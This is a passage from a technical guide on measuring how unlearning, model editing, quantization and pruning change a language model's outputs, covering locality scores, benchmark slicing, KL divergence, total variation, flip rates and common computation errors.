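A tester with access to the model's internals can measure closeness directly. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compared the model's representations of retained examples with those of the forget set, and found that the closer examples lost more of their original wording after unlearning.

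The test should use different neighbours from those used in training. Unlearning methods usually train on some retain examples to protect them, but that protection may not extend to other examples. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) retested models that had seemed to forget and retain well when the retention test reused the training examples. New questions, ranging from the target itself to distant topics, showed that the models had kept much of what they should have forgotten and lost much of what they should have kept.

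### Whether edit locality is measured properly

The score can be wrong even with good neighbour prompts. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines three common scores that all rely on a reference answer from the dataset. Exact match checks whether the edited model generates the reference string. Token accuracy is computed by feeding the model the reference answer (teacher forcing) and counting how many of its tokens the model ranks first. The preference score measures whether the model assigns the old answer a higher probability than the one the edit introduced.

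One criticism of reference answers is that they often differ from what the baseline would have said. On 2,000 questions from the ZsRE dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the reference only about 33% of the time before any edit. Even where it agreed, it produced the exact string in only 0.5% of cases, since it might write "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

The second criticism is that fluency inflates the scores. After "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are likely whatever the question. Token accuracy was 40.6% on the questions where Llama agreed with the reference and 37.6% on those where it did not, so the score barely depends on whether the model gets the fact right.

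Finally, each item counts as either right or wrong. If the probability of an answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the score usually stays the same.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with the unedited one and dropping the reference answer. Both of their measures use the next-token distribution at the end of the question. One is KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the baseline's probabilities to the modified model's, which Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had already applied to neighbour prompts. The other is top-k overlap:

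$$\text{overlap}_k(q) = \frac{|S_k(q,\theta) \cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k}$$

where S_k is the set of the k most probable tokens after question q, θ is the original model and θ* the edited one. If the original's top five are "Paris", "London", "the", "Rome" and "Lyon", and the edited model's are "Rome", "Paris", "the", "Vatican" and "Milan", they share three, and the overlap is 60%. With k = 1, the measure is simply how often both models have the same first choice.

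To test the measures, they edited 2,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct at once with a method called MEMIT, which has a penalty for disturbing other knowledge. They varied the weight of the penalty from 150 to 1.5 million. A smaller penalty should mean more damage, and a good score should show it. These are some of their results on a version of CounterFact:

| Penalty weight | Exact match | Preference score | KL divergence | Same first choice |
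|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.3% | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 15,000 (usual setting) | 23.4% | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 150 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

At the usual setting, the edit changed the most probable token on nearly a quarter of the questions, yet exact match rose.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the older scores correlate only weakly with the penalty. That is fair for exact match, whose rank correlation was 0.20 (1 means perfect agreement), but the preference score reached 0.87 on Llama, and 0.97 and 1.00 on two other models. The preference score's weakness is that it moved by only 2.6 points over the whole range on Llama, though it moved by 17.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. The new measures ordered the settings perfectly, except for KL divergence in one case on Qwen.

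They then compared ten editing methods. On ZsRE, PMET beat MEMIT on both older scores, by 9.9% to 5.1% on exact match and 47.8% to 43.3% on token accuracy. But PMET kept the original first choice on only 13.1% of questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT, so the choice between the two methods depends on which score is used.

The new measures also ranked the ten methods much more consistently across the two datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.10 for the old ones. The 0.10 is partly an artifact, because one of the two correlations averaged to get it appears to compare the preference score on one dataset with token accuracy on the other. Consistent rankings also don't establish that a measure is correct.

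A method can achieve high locality by hardly editing the model. On the CounterFact data, the WISE method kept 97.7% of first choices, but its edits succeeded only 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the unedited model. The report therefore has to include results for the target stratum as well.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cover only the first token of the reply. Two thousand edits with short answers may teach a model to reply with a bare name. Its first token would then change from "The" to "Hugo", even though its answer is still that Hugo Weaving played the part. That would also explain why exact match on ZsRE rose from 0.2% to about 5% after editing. The new measures therefore measure fidelity, and a tester still has to check the meaning of the whole answer to show that a fact survived.

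### Where the prompts come from

Benchmarks are convenient because other people's results are available for comparison. But they are public, so their questions may be in the training data of either model, and many consist of short multiple-choice questions in English. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods, suggests that they may also be biased by how these methods are developed. Developers routinely check their work on MMLU and similar tests, so they may have favored methods that do well there and neglected whatever those tests leave out.

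Logged conversations are the closest match to what users want, if the users consent to their use. But people stop asking for things that a model does badly, so the logs underrepresent the baseline's weak points and also miss anyone who gave up on the product. Long conversations have another problem, because they contain the baseline's earlier replies. When a tester replays one, the modified model has to continue from text that it might never have written. (Logs can also turn up changes that nobody thought to test, if testers search them without a fixed question.)

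Hand-written probes can test a specific topic, such as the competitor's chief executive, but they find only the failures that their writer thought of. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built their harder test by inspecting failures by hand, which they describe as slow and costly. To test refusals, the writer also has to match risky prompts with harmless ones.

Generated prompts take little effort to produce and can cover thousands of cases, but they repeat the patterns of the model that wrote them. TOFU's invented authors probably have this weakness. If the baseline writes the prompts, they may also favor it over the modified model.

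A mix of sources helps only if the tester scores each source's prompts separately. Otherwise, a gain on generated prompts can hide a loss on logged ones.

Prompts from any source may overlap with the data used to make the modified model. If a fine-tuning set contains the test questions, the model can score higher by memorizing them. Training on different questions in the same format can also raise the score, for example by teaching the model to end its answer with a single letter that the grading program recognizes.

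Compression can also involve overlap. Many methods decide which weights to preserve by running sample text, called calibration data, through the model. Von Rad and colleagues used one such method, SparseGPT, to remove half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. The pruned model solved 36.9% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K when calibrated on ordinary web text, and 55.0% when calibrated on training examples from GSM8K, the harder MATH set and the science test ARC.

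The calibration examples came from the same families as the test questions, though they were not the questions themselves. The improvement could therefore mean that the model kept more reasoning ability in general or that it kept what these particular tests need. The other scores do not show which. MMLU, which was not in the calibration data, rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. But on Qwen-2.5-7B, the same change raised MATH from 43.2% to 59.0% and lowered both MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by less than a point. Overlap also does not always help. After the same calibration, a 4-bit version of Qwen fell from 54.4% to 42.5% on ARC, which had supplied some of the calibration data.

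A tester should ask for both the calibration data and the fine-tuning data, and keep at least one set of prompts from a family that appears in neither.

### Damage that an average hides

Von Rad and colleagues tested seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B depended heavily on the choice of test. GPTQ is a 4-bit quantization method, and Minitron-Depth is a model made by removing half of the original's layers and training the rest to imitate the original.

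| Test | Original | GPTQ | Minitron-Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 61.4% | 61.4% | 60.9% |
| GSM8K (multi-step arithmetic) | 76.8% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 30.2% | 19.8% | 5.6% |
| Global-MMLU-Lite (15 languages) | 56.0% | 49.3% | 42.8% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.3% | 25.3% | 14.0% |

Minitron-Depth lost more than half of its arithmetic score but did nearly as well as the original on MMLU, so a buyer who looked only at MMLU would miss the loss. The loss also depends on the model. GPTQ lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by only 3 points, compared with more than 10 for Llama.

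Multiple-choice tests can also make damage look small. Von Rad and colleagues report the share of the original score that a compressed model retains. The original Llama scored 33.3% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25%. A model that guessed every answer would therefore retain 75% of the original score.

With GPTQ, the model lost nothing on English MMLU and almost 7 points on the multilingual test. English itself fell from 69.75% to 62.75% on the multilingual test, slightly more than the average of the other 14 languages, so the difference between the two results must come partly from the test or how it was run, and not only from the language. Pruning gives clearer evidence of greater damage to other languages. After a method called Wanda removed half the weights, English lost 11.0 points and the other languages lost 15.6 on average.

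The average over languages also hides large differences. With GPTQ, the Arabic score fell by 11 points, from 53% to 42%, while the Bengali score fell by less than one. The Bengali score had less room to fall, since the original model scored only 45.5%, and in Yoruba the original scored 35.25%, just 10 points above guessing. A small drop in a language where the original was already weak is therefore poor evidence that compression preserved the model's ability in that language.

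Prompts that call for long replies should be grouped separately because small errors can build up. Suppose a modified model has a 0.1% chance at each token of making a mistake that ruins the answer. A 10-token answer then fails about 1% of the time, and a 1,000-token solution about 63% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real models sometimes correct their own mistakes and the chances are not independent. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that errors build up in this way when quantized models do worse at math. But in their tests the long replies were also the ones that needed reasoning, so the results cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. A tester could separate the two by asking for long but easy output, such as a copy of a table with one column removed.

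Long contexts need a separate test because short prompts don't measure whether a model can still find a sentence in the middle of a contract. Evaluators can place the same sentence in documents of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 words, ask both models the same question about it, and report the modified model's drop in accuracy at each length.

Capability slices don't replace tests of disposition either. Across 17 compressed models, von Rad and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.04 between retained performance and retained safety. Their safety score is rough, because the automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 8 of 13 sampled replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Still, the result gives no reason to infer safety from accuracy.

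### Weighting and reporting the slices

The overall change is a weighted sum of the changes in the slices:

$$\Delta = \sum_s w_s\,\Delta_s$$

where w_s is the share of prompts in slice s and Δ_s the change in score there. Suppose Swahili makes up 3% of a service's traffic, and a new version loses 10 points on it while everything else stays the same. The average falls by 0.03 × 10, or 0.3 points, which most readers would dismiss as noise. If the other 97% gains half a point, the average even rises by about 0.2. For a service that answers 100,000 questions a day, the loss still means 300 more wrong answers in Swahili every day.

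If 3% of traffic is in Swahili, a test set of 1,000 prompts drawn in proportion to traffic would include only 30 Swahili prompts, too few to show much. It is better to oversample small slices and apply the traffic weights only when computing the average.

The report should then give each slice its own row, with the number of prompts, both models' scores and the change, and should name the worst slice next to the average. For GPTQ on Llama, it would list an average loss of 6.7 points over 15 languages and a loss of 11.0 points in Arabic, on about 400 questions. With many slices, one will look bad by chance, so testers should retest the worst one on new prompts before acting on it.

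## Measuring the distance between output distributions

A divergence measures how much two models' next-token distributions differ after the same text. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It detects changes in probability even when the model's answer, and therefore its score, stays the same.

### The common divergences

Write p for the baseline's next-token distribution and q for the modified model's. The KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, is

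$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Each term carries the baseline's probability as its weight, so KL mainly penalizes the modified model for dropping tokens that the baseline was likely to write. If the modified model gives zero probability to a token that the baseline sometimes writes, KL is infinite.

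KL(q‖p), the reverse direction, mainly penalizes the modified model for producing outputs that the baseline rarely produces. If the baseline answers "yes" and "no" equally often, while the modified model answers "yes" 99% of the time, the forward KL is 1.61 nats and the reverse is 0.64. Exchanging the two models' distributions would exchange these values. Studies of compression usually report the forward direction, and "KL" without a stated direction means forward KL.

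Total variation adds up the changes in probability and halves the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|$$

Total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the same in both directions.

Two other measures are also symmetric and bounded. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average m = (p + q)/2, and the Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities:

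$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_v\left(\sqrt{p(v)}-\sqrt{q(v)}\right)^2}$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, and Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1.

These values are for two modifications of a model with a three-token vocabulary. In one case the baseline's top two tokens have similar probabilities, and in the other one token is clearly the most probable.

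| | Close contest | Clear favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline p | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Modified model q | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.022 | 0.051 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Hellinger | 0.075 | 0.122 |
| Most likely token changes | yes | no |

KL is larger for the modification that preserves the greedy choice than for the one that changes it. This happens because KL depends on probability ratios, and the second token's probability triples when there is a clear favorite but rises by only a quarter when the top two tokens are close. Total variation is the same in both cases, so at a single position it doesn't show whether the greedy choice changed either.

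### From one token to a whole reply

When two models write freely, their replies soon diverge, and comparing their fiftieth tokens then mixes the effect of the modification with the effect of different preceding words. Teacher forcing avoids this. The tester feeds one fixed text of T tokens to both models and averages the divergence over its positions:

$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

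Here p_t and q_t are the two models' distributions for token t, given the same earlier tokens. Testers average total variation in the same way. The token flip rate is the share of positions at which the two models' most likely tokens differ.

KL has a convenient property called the chain rule. If P and Q are the distributions over complete replies, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\right]$$

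so the divergence between whole replies is the expected sum of the token-level values. With 0.01 nats per token and replies of 500 tokens, it is 5 nats. Total variation doesn't add up like this, since it cannot exceed 1, but small values still compound. Suppose total variation is 0.01 at every token, and the two models share their random choices so as to agree as often as possible at each step. They will write the same first 100 tokens about 37% of the time and the same first 500 less than 1% of the time.

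The chain rule requires text sampled from the baseline. For text sampled from the modified model, the same rule gives the reverse KL. For text that a person wrote, or that the baseline produced by greedy decoding, the average is still a useful comparison, but it does not equal the divergence between replies.

The source of the text can also determine whether a change is detected. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model refuse half of a set of harmless chemistry questions that the baseline always answered. When both models are scored on the baseline's answers, their predictions differ at the first token, where half of the modified model's probability has moved to an apology. This gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, at that token. Once the answer has begun "To balance this equation, first", both models may continue alike. If they do, the KL averaged over a 300-token answer is only 0.0023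 nats, even though the modified model refuses half the questions. Scoring some of the modified model's own replies, and reporting the first few tokens separately, would expose the change.

### How distance turns into changed tokens

A buyer who reads that a compressed copy has a KL of 0.02 probably wants to know how many of its choices changed. The preprint *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) tested how well the different measures indicate that number. It covers 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The nine kinds of alteration included several forms of quantization and pruning, removing whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights. Each copy and its original read the same text under teacher forcing. Most of that text was the original models' greedy replies to math problems, multiple-choice questions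 and Wikipedia excerpts, and the rest was real Wikipedia prose.

The flip rate closely followed total variation. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy with a total variation of 0.02 should therefore change its most likely token at about 2% of positions, whatever the compression method. The ratio rose somewhat with the uncertainty of the text, from 1.00 on math solutions to 1.21 on real Wikipedia prose.

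A simplified case shows why the ratio should be near 1. In it, a model always chooses between two tokens, and the more likely token's probability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across positions. A modification moves that probability by 0.02 at every position, up or down with equal chance, so total variation is 0.02. The top token can change only where its probability was between 0.50 and 0.52, which is 4% of positions. The move is downward at half of those, so 2% of tokens flip. Real models have more near-ties, which adds flips, but modifying them also moves probability among tokens too unlikely to become the top choice, which adds total variation. The two effects nearly cancel in Felicio's data.

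The ratio near 1 is a regularity of these models and alterations, and nothing guarantees it in general. Provably, a token flips only if total variation at that position is at least half of the baseline's lead. In the close contest above, the lead is 0.1, so a total variation of 0.05 could be enough. The clear-favorite case would require at least 0.425. This condition sets an upper limit on the flip rate, but the compressed copies' flip rates were a median of only 16% of that limit.

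For one model on one collection of text, flips grew roughly with the square root of KL rather than in proportion to it. A small shift in a model's logits moves the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to its size, but it raises KL in proportion to its size squared. Cutting KL to a quarter therefore only halves the flips. Felicio found this in versions of Google's Gemma 3 given extra training to tolerate 4-bit storage. Their KL was 0.29 to 0.57 times that of ordinary 4-bit rounding, but they had 0.55 to 0.77 times as many flips. The square-root relation held up to a KL of about 0.25 nats. Beyond that, KL increasingly understated the number of flips, and at 2 bits per weight, where nearly every token flipped, the relation broke down.

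### Why KL figures from different reports don't compare

The factor that converts the square root of KL into flips varied more than fourfold, from 0.130 to 0.565, across the 54 combinations of model and text. Most of this variation comes from averaging KL across tokens before taking the square root. For example, a compressed copy could have the same average KL of 0.01 nats on two texts, with every token at 0.01 on the first, but one token in ten at 0.1 and the rest at zero on the second. Flips depend on the square root of each token's KL. This is 0.1 for every token on the first text, while on the second it is 0.316 for one token in ten and zero for the rest, an average of 0.032. The second text therefore has about a third as many flips, though the reported KL is the same for both.

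Math solutions resemble the uneven text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few carry the divergence. Ordinary prose is closer to the even one. Felicio measured the consequences by taking all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checking whether each measure gave the smaller value to the copy with fewer flips. These are the shares of pairs that each measure put in the wrong order:

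| Pairs compared | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different text | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and text | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is thus a sound way to rank several compressed copies of one model on one text, but comparing KL values across reports is misleading about one time in ten. Taking the square root at each token before averaging, or averaging Hellinger distance, would remove most of the problem, but published reports rarely give either. A tester who can run both models on the relevant prompts can count the flips, which takes no more computation than a divergence. Total variation is more useful when only a published figure is available. It also describes sampled text, for which flips alone are incomplete.

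Felicio then tested the results with predictions registered before the data existed. On a new collection of Python programs, with eight of the same models, the square-root law held for all eight. So did the prediction about the ratio of flips to total variation, which stayed between 0.98 and 1.05. Three more detailed predictions about KL failed for at least half of the models. One of them, that every kind of compression would fall within 5.5% of a shared KL curve, failed for all eight, with deviations as large as 43%. That test was strict, since only 38% of the original combinations would have passed it. But the range allowed for the ratio was wide, from 0.76 to 1.29, so the narrow spread of the measured ratios is better evidence than the fact that they fell within that range.

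A further registered test used three new models and compressed copies running on real low-precision software, whereas the main study had only simulated low precision. The ratio stayed within the expected band for 37 of 38 such copies. But on code it fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and just below its registered minimum for another model. Predicting flips on one text from total variation measured on another gave a median error of 10% to 16%, compared with 34% to 53% for KL.

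Such predictions are useful in speculative decoding, where a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and a larger one accepts those consistent with its own output distribution. The speedup depends on how many drafted tokens the larger model accepts. In tests with two large models on the vLLM serving software, total variation predicted acceptance under greedy decoding with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%. KL, with a conversion factor from earlier text, was off by 2.5% to 5.1% on math and by 18% to 22% on code.

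The discussion so far concerns compression. The argument for a ratio near 1 assumes that when two tokens have similar probabilities, a modification pushes them toward a flip as often as away from one. Compression pushes them toward a flip almost exactly half the time, but fine-tuning may not. If training makes a model slightly less sure of everything, total variation rises and nothing flips. If training favors the second choice wherever two tokens are close, the flip rate in the two-token example doubles to 4% with the same total variation. Felicio therefore warns that the ratio has to be checked, not assumed, for fine-tuned models.

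### What a KL of 0.01 or 0.1 means

KL is the average evidence per token, in text from the baseline, that the text came from the baseline rather than the modified model. Someone who knows both models' probabilities and starts with even odds typically reaches odds of 20 to 1 after 3 nats of evidence. That takes about 300 tokens (a few paragraphs) at 0.01 nats per token, and about 30 tokens (little more than a sentence) at 0.1.

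Combining this with Felicio's median conversion factors for math solutions (0.22) and real Wikipedia prose (0.46) gives a rough table:

| Average KL per token | Tokens to reach 20 to 1 | Flips, math solutions | Flips, Wikipedia prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 3,000 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 nats | 300 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.1 nats | 30 | 7% | 15% |

In the same study, plain rounding gave a median KL of 0.0009 nats at 8 bits per weight, 0.108 at 4 bits, and 0.340 at 3 bits. Some models reached 0.75 at 4 bits.

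A developer still has to decide how small is small enough. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, propose a pass mark based on total variation. Their measure is the expected acceptance rate, which adds up the probability that the two models have in common at each position:

$$\mathrm{EAR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_v \min\big(p_i(v),\,q_i(v)\big)$$

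where N is the number of positions. Over the full vocabulary, this is 1 minus the average total variation. In both of the three-token examples above, it is 0.9. It is the best rate of agreement that the two models could reach if they shared their random choices. Two independent samples agree much less often, even when both come from the same model.

Helcig and colleagues call a compressed copy "distribution-lossless" if this rate is at least 0.99. Their weaker standard, "task-lossless", requires benchmark scores to stay within the variation that sampling produces, which in practice meant keeping 99% of the original's average. By choosing each layer's precision separately, they met the weaker standard with 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight, depending on the model, and the stronger one with 5.0 to 6.6 bits, though for some models they relaxed the 0.99 target to 0.985. They report that a rate of 0.99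 generally goes with a KL well below 0.01 nats, so a copy at 0.01 nats would usually fail the stronger standard.

A copy can be task-lossless without being distribution-lossless. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B made with QTIP kept 99.9% of the original's benchmark average but had an acceptance rate of only 0.954. Such differences can cost money even when the answers stay right. On grade-school math, a task-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B wrote 2.2% more reasoning tokens than the original, while the distribution-lossless copy wrote no extra ones. The 0.99 threshold is still a convention. Because small differences compound, a copy that passes will usually diverge from the original in a long reply, even when both use the same random choices.

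Their results also include a small example of the ordering problem. QTIP's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B had a KL of 0.017 and an acceptance rate of 0.952. Its copy of the 70-billion-weight model had a larger KL, 0.024, but a slightly better acceptance rate of 0.954.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, offer a wider frame of reference. They use a method from Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, which computes the probability that each model gives to each of 10,000 short passages and relies on the approximation

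$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(P_i,P_j)\approx \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\log P_i(x)-\log P_j(x)\big]$$

where x is a passage and P_i and P_j are two models. The approximation assumes that both models are close to the true source of the text. Dividing by the average length of a passage gives a KL in bits per byte. These are some of their medians (Pythia is a family of models with public snapshots from throughout training):

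| Comparison | KL, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Pythia snapshots 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 |
| Pythia snapshots 1,000 steps apart, early in training | 0.067 |
| Pythia models trained with different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
| Random pair of the same model type | 0.95 |
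| Random pair of any type | 2.2 |

If a token averages four bytes, 0.1 nats per token is about 0.036 bits per byte. That falls between the two Pythia snapshot rows, so it is comparable to the change from a thousand steps of training. A KL of 0.01 nats per token would be smaller than any value in the table.

The quantization rows are inconsistent with these results. The same conversion turns 0.44 bits per byte into about 1.2 nats per token, more than a thousand times Felicio's median for 8-bit rounding. The two studies used different models, text, software and estimators, but none of these differences obviously explains such a large factor. The method can detect very small differences, since Oyama and colleagues measured 0.0000046 bits per byte between Llama-3-8B and another upload under almost the same name. Two details suggest that the 0.44 reflects something besides rounding. Going from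 8 bits to 4 barely raised the figure, while Felicio found a rise of about a hundredfold. Within a model type, 8-bit quantization also changed the passage probabilities in nearly the same pattern for every model. The quantization rows are therefore an unreliable reference for interpreting a KL computed token by token.

### Errors in the computation

#### Truncation

A model's vocabulary may contain more than 100,000 tokens, and testers often save probabilities for only the most likely ones. The measured KL divergence depends on how they treat the rest. Suppose the baseline gives two leading tokens 0.45 each and spreads 0.1 over all the others, while the modified model gives the leaders 0.495 each and the others 0.01 in total. Summing the KL terms for the two leaders alone gives −0.086 nats, which is impossible because KL divergence can't be negative. Treating all the other tokens as a single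 extra token adds 0.230, for a total of 0.144.

Merging the remainder in this way can underestimate a divergence, but it can't overestimate it or make it negative. Felicio kept the baseline's top 64 tokens and merged the rest. Using the full vocabulary typically raised the KL by only 0.3%, but for one copy in twenty it raised it by 11% or more. Helcig and colleagues kept only the top ten tokens, arguing that the rest have negligible probability. That assumption is reasonable for confident predictions, but less so for open-ended prose, where many words could come next.

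#### Rounding

KL is hardest to compute accurately when the two models are almost the same, because its terms are then much larger than their sum and nearly cancel. If the baseline gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the modified model gives them 0.501 and 0.499, the two terms are −0.000999 and +0.001001, which sum to 0.000002. A computer that kept only three significant digits would round the second term to 0.00100 and report 0.000001, half the true value.

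In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) show that this happens in PyTorch, a software library many researchers use to build and test models. They compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with compressed copies of itself on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text, using 16-bit arithmetic. For an 8-bit GPTQ copy, PyTorch's usual KL function understated the average by 19% and gave a negative KL for 30% of tokens. With its default averaging method, the function returned exactly zero. A different PyTorch function returned infinity for 98% of tokens, because rounding to 16 bits had turned many small probabilities into zero.

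Replacing negative values with zero, as is usually advised, hides the most visible errors and leaves the positive ones. When only the KL function was repaired, the divergence was still wrong by at least 1% for almost all tokens, because the probabilities had lost digits before they reached the function. Yang and colleagues recommend computing the divergence from the logits and never from rounded probabilities. Their version does this, uses 64-bit arithmetic for the sensitive steps, and matched the reference value for every token.

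These errors can affect decisions when engineers compress one layer at a time, rank the layers by the resulting KL and leave the most sensitive ones uncompressed. With PyTorch's function in 16-bit arithmetic, 24 of the model's 28 layers had a negative average KL. In the worst configuration, the faulty ranking led to a mixed-precision model whose true KL was 9.8% higher than necessary, though the most common configuration still resulted in the right choice of layers.

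Rounding also distorts flip counts. BF16 logits are rounded so coarsely that the top two tokens are sometimes exactly tied, which Felicio observed at a median of about 1% of greedy steps. When a modification is very mild, these ties account for most of the flips. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit arithmetic removes the ties.

Even an exactly computed KL has a noise floor, because the way a model is run slightly changes its output distribution. A model can process a text all at once or token by token, reusing stored results from earlier tokens. Yang and colleagues measured a true KL of 0.0011 nats between these two methods for one unmodified model in BF16. That is about the size of Felicio's median KL for 8-bit rounding, so the tester should run both models the same way.

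#### Estimating from samples

Some services reveal the probability of each token they write but not of the alternatives. A tester can then estimate KL by averaging log(p/q) over tokens that the baseline sampled. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. In the clear-favorite example, log(p/q) is 0.118 for the first token, −1.099 for the second and zero for the third, and the true KL of 0.051 is their weighted average. With 100 sampled tokens, the standard error is about 0.027, about half the true KL, and the estimate can come out negative. Reducing the standard error to a twentieth of the true KL takes about 10,000 tokens.

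With access to both full distributions, the tester can avoid most of this noise by adding up all the terms at each position, as the formula for KL prescribes. Chance then enters only through the choice of text. A standard error should treat each reply or document as one observation, since neighboring tokens depend on each other. (Where a service returns only text, without probabilities, a tester has to fall back on comparing samples, as in the audit of Llama services.)

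#### Different tokenizers

Token-by-token comparison requires both models to split text into the same tokens. If the original encodes "unhappiness" as one token and the modified model encodes it as "un" and "happiness", their next-token distributions cover different sets of options, so the comparison can't be summed over a shared vocabulary. This is rarely a problem for compressed models, but a version update may bring a new tokenizer, and fine-tuning sometimes adds tokens.

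Two results may not be comparable even if each comes from a matched pair. Longer tokens contain more text, so the divergence per token is usually higher. Measuring in bits per byte avoids this problem, which is why Oyama and colleagues could place more than 1,000 models on one map. Their method compares the probabilities of whole passages, so the models' tokens don't need to match. But it can't show where in a passage the models disagree, and it relies on the approximation's assumption that both models fit the text well.

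### When some distance is intended

For a fine-tuned model, unlike a compressed copy, a divergence of zero would mean that the training had failed. If a company trains a model to answer in a structured format, the first token of nearly every reply should change from a word like "Here" to an opening brace. If the baseline gave "Here" a probability of 0.9 and the modified model gives it 0.001, that token alone contributes about 6 nats to the KL divergence.

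The average over all prompts is therefore a poor measure of where the model changed. Testers should compute the divergence separately for target prompts, near neighbors and remote prompts. A support model that diverges from its original by 0.5 nats per token on support chats and 0.002 on algebra has changed mostly where its developer wanted it to. A model that diverges by 0.25 on both may have nearly the same average over an evenly mixed test set, even though it has changed as much on algebra as on support chats.

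Fine-tuned models also differ greatly in how far they move from their base models. Kishino and colleagues compared 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models. The median KL was 0.40 bits per byte but the mean was 1.5, so a few models must have moved very far. A new style of reply and a new field of knowledge can both produce a large KL.

Some training methods limit this movement by adding a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The penalty usually applies to replies in the new task, so a small divergence there doesn't establish that the model has kept its older abilities. Two versions of the support model could have the same KL on support chats, one because it adopted a new greeting and the other because it no longer adds up invoices correctly. Finding out whether distance on the new task predicts forgetting requires testing the old tasks.

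### A divergence has size but no sign

Suppose a baseline answers "7 × 8" with 54 at probability 0.6 and with 56 at 0.4, and a modified model swaps these probabilities. The KL divergence is 0.081 nats and the total variation distance is 0.2. Both figures would be the same if the baseline had given 56 a probability of 0.6 and the modification had lowered it to 0.4. No divergence between output distributions can distinguish the improvement from the decline, because its formula doesn't include which answer is correct.

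The same thing happens with real models. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL on grade-school math problems (0.10 nats) and nearly the same flip rate. The copy pruned by deleting the smallest weights scored 33.3 points lower than the original on those problems, while the copy pruned with Wanda scored 4.8 points higher.

Within one method of compression, distance and damage can still go together. Helcig and colleagues found that the share of benchmark accuracy lost rises roughly in proportion to KL when the compression is mild:

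$$\text{share of accuracy kept}\approx 1-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$$

They measure the slope α once for each model by compressing the model to a known precision and running the benchmarks. If a KL of 0.05 comes with a 2% accuracy loss, α is 0.4, and keeping 99% of the accuracy allows a KL of 0.025. They also compare the finished model's actual KL with the prediction and reject the result if the two are too far apart. Predicting accuracy loss from KL works here because similar rounding errors do similar harm, and because the slope was measured on benchmarks with known answers.

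The relation doesn't carry over to other methods. Among the 4-bit copies of Llama-3.3-70B, the one made with YAQA had a lower KL than the one made with QTIP (0.015 vs. 0.024) but kept slightly less of the original's accuracy (99.5% vs. 99.9%). The accuracy difference is small enough to be noise, but KL doesn't reliably rank near-identical copies by quality in larger comparisons either. To learn whether the changed tokens made the model better or worse, a tester has to score its answers.

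## Answers that change while the score stays the same

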